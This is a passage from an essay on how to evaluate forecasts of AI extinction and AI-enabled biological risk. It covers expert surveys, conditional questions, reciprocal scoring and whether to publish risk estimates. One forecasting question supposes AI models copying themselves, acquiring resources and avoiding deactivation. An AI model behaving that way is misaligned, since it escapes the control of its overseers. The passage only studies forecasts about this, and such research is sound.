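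Evaluators can make the same mistake when they check calibration. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, never by what happened. In its supermarket examples, any product that sold nothing on a given day must have had too high a forecast, because nobody predicts negative sales. Similarly, if a forecaster gives each of 100 possible AI incidents a 5% chance and five happen, the 100 forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a critic who starts from the five incidents will find that the forecaster thought every one of them very unlikely.

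### Early-warning questions

Evaluators can't score forecasts of extinction, but they can ask about an earlier event that would be evidence about the risk. Each forecaster gives a probability for that event and states what their risk estimate would become if it happened and if it didn't. The most useful questions resolve within a few years, and their answers would bring opposing forecasters' estimates closer together.

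The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, and each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The group that was worried about AI put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said the two groups came to understand each other's arguments but hardly converged. Learning the answer to the best question they found that would be settled by 2030 would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

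One question was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their risk estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. To be coherent, they would have to lower their estimate to 0.09% if it didn't happen. On average, they therefore expected the answer to change their estimate by about 0.02 percentage points.

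The groups disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, against 40% for the worried group. Early-warning questions are poorly suited to this disagreement because a few years without warning signs would be compatible with both views. Evaluators also cannot rely on general forecasting skill, since short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear link to beliefs about long-term risk.

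### Conditional questions and biological risk

An evaluator can score a conditional forecast of disaster only if the condition comes true, but officials can use the forecast in advance to decide which developments should trigger a response.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The table shows the median expert's probability of such an epidemic occurring in 2028.

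| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The figures suggest that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Oddly, though, the median expert thought a good test result slightly more dangerous than AI actually enabling half of non-experts to make a virus. Unless the experts took the test result as a sign of much broader abilities, their conditional answers can't be very precise.

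Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. AI had probably also achieved a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

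If the medians described one coherent person, that person could have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the condition came true, they should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar outbreak in 2028, after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants and the exact definition differed. Some participants may not have known about the result, while others may have decided that the test was easier than it had seemed. Either way, people are poor at predicting how they will react to a warning.

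The second survey also included an early-warning question that resolved quickly. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025.

| Forecast or result | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
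| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is reasonable because the result corresponds to about five successes in one group and four in the other, and AI models have improved a lot since.

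An evaluator who saw only the virology test would conclude that experts underestimate AI's contribution to biological risk, but the laboratory trial alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. Early warnings are therefore most useful in sets that cover different steps toward a disaster. Even then, they test beliefs about those steps and not the final probability. That probability is hard to test directly, because it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5% at odds of 20 to 1.

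### When a condition is not a cause

Policymakers often want to know whether an action would reduce the risk, and conditional forecasts can mislead them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who believes masks save lives may still expect more COVID deaths if the government mandates masks, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

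The same problem would affect a question about pausing AI development. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a frightening AI incident, and governments would order a pause in 80% of the futures with an incident and 10% of those without. The risk of catastrophe without a pause is 10% after an incident and 1% otherwise, and a pause halves it in both cases. The correct conditional forecasts are a 4.0% risk if there is a pause and 1.8% if there isn't. Comparing these forecasts makes a pause appear to double the risk, although it halves it.

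Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume that a government immediately adopts a particular policy, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with a forecast that makes no such assumption. This question addresses the policy's effect, but no outcome can settle it because nobody can observe the same world both with and without the policy.

Alexander describes a possible way around this, in which AI forecasters answer a separate conditional question for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but not for AI. No study has yet shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect. Researchers can use a game to test whether a forecaster understands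 causes in general, but they can't get the missing facts about AI catastrophes from it.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups, then pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to try to estimate the true probability.

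Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID cases, which all resolved within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for predicting a superforecaster panel's answers (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against the real outcomes.

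That result concerns only people's central estimates. Karger and colleagues also compared whole distributions, and reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, at −0.51 against −0.61. But they scored each distribution by the squared distance between the outcome and each of five percentiles, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number for all five. This penalises honest uncertainty, and the experiment doesn't show whether reciprocal scoring produces well-calibrated intervals.

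The experiment was also an easy case, because the superforecasters whose answers people had to predict were competing to match real outcomes. No group can be scored against real outcomes on extinction. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. If all three say zero without doing any research, none of them can gain by changing their answer. That answer stops being stable if one forecaster is known to work hard and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number, but careful research on AI extinction has led people to very different numbers.

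Reciprocal scoring can also penalize dissent. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%, expects to score best by saying 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a group with a strong record, and that private information rarely stays private in large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But larger groups don't resolve disagreements about AI extinction, because the people who disagree mostly interpret the same facts differently.

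The scale used to measure error also matters. If the payment depends on the squared distance between probabilities, a forecaster who says 3% when the other group's median is 0.38% loses only 0.0007, which gives them little reason to work on a closer estimate. Measuring the distance between the logarithms of the probabilities would penalize the same error much more heavily.

In the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This is some evidence for the lower estimates if skill at predicting people correlates with skill at predicting events. But superforecasters made up about half of the participants, and people may find it easier to predict views close to their own.

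### Whether to publish the numbers

Given these problems, some critics think nobody should publish such probabilities. The blog AI as Normal Technology argues that the estimates are too uncertain, and supported by too little evidence, to act on. The tournament's results support part of this criticism. An estimate that can change by orders of magnitude with the format of the question is not a measurement, and reporting it as "0.38%" overstates its precision.

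In his interview, Karger agrees that researchers don't know how to elicit very small probabilities well, and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the tournament's figures. He argues for publishing the figures anyway because people who debate AI policy already rely on unstated beliefs about the risk. With published figures, they can say whether they are more or less worried than a known group, and why. He compares this to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have tracked for decades. The comparison is only partly convincing, since inflation is measured regularly and economists can check which forecasters were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts over one to five years could save a great many lives.

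Governments have to decide whether to take precautions even if nobody publishes an estimate of the risk. A government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the risk were too small to justify it. The stronger case is therefore for publishing the estimates as a record of opinion, with the full range of answers and the wording of the question.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the precaution. With 8 billion people alive, a measure that cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth would save an expected 24 million lives if the risk is 3%, and 3 million if it is 0.38%. Either figure would justify a cheap measure, such as better testing of new models. A long pause that cut the risk by the same proportion but caused 10 million deaths by delaying medical advances would be worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk at 0.00002% or less, in which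 case cutting it by a tenth would save an expected 160 lives at most.
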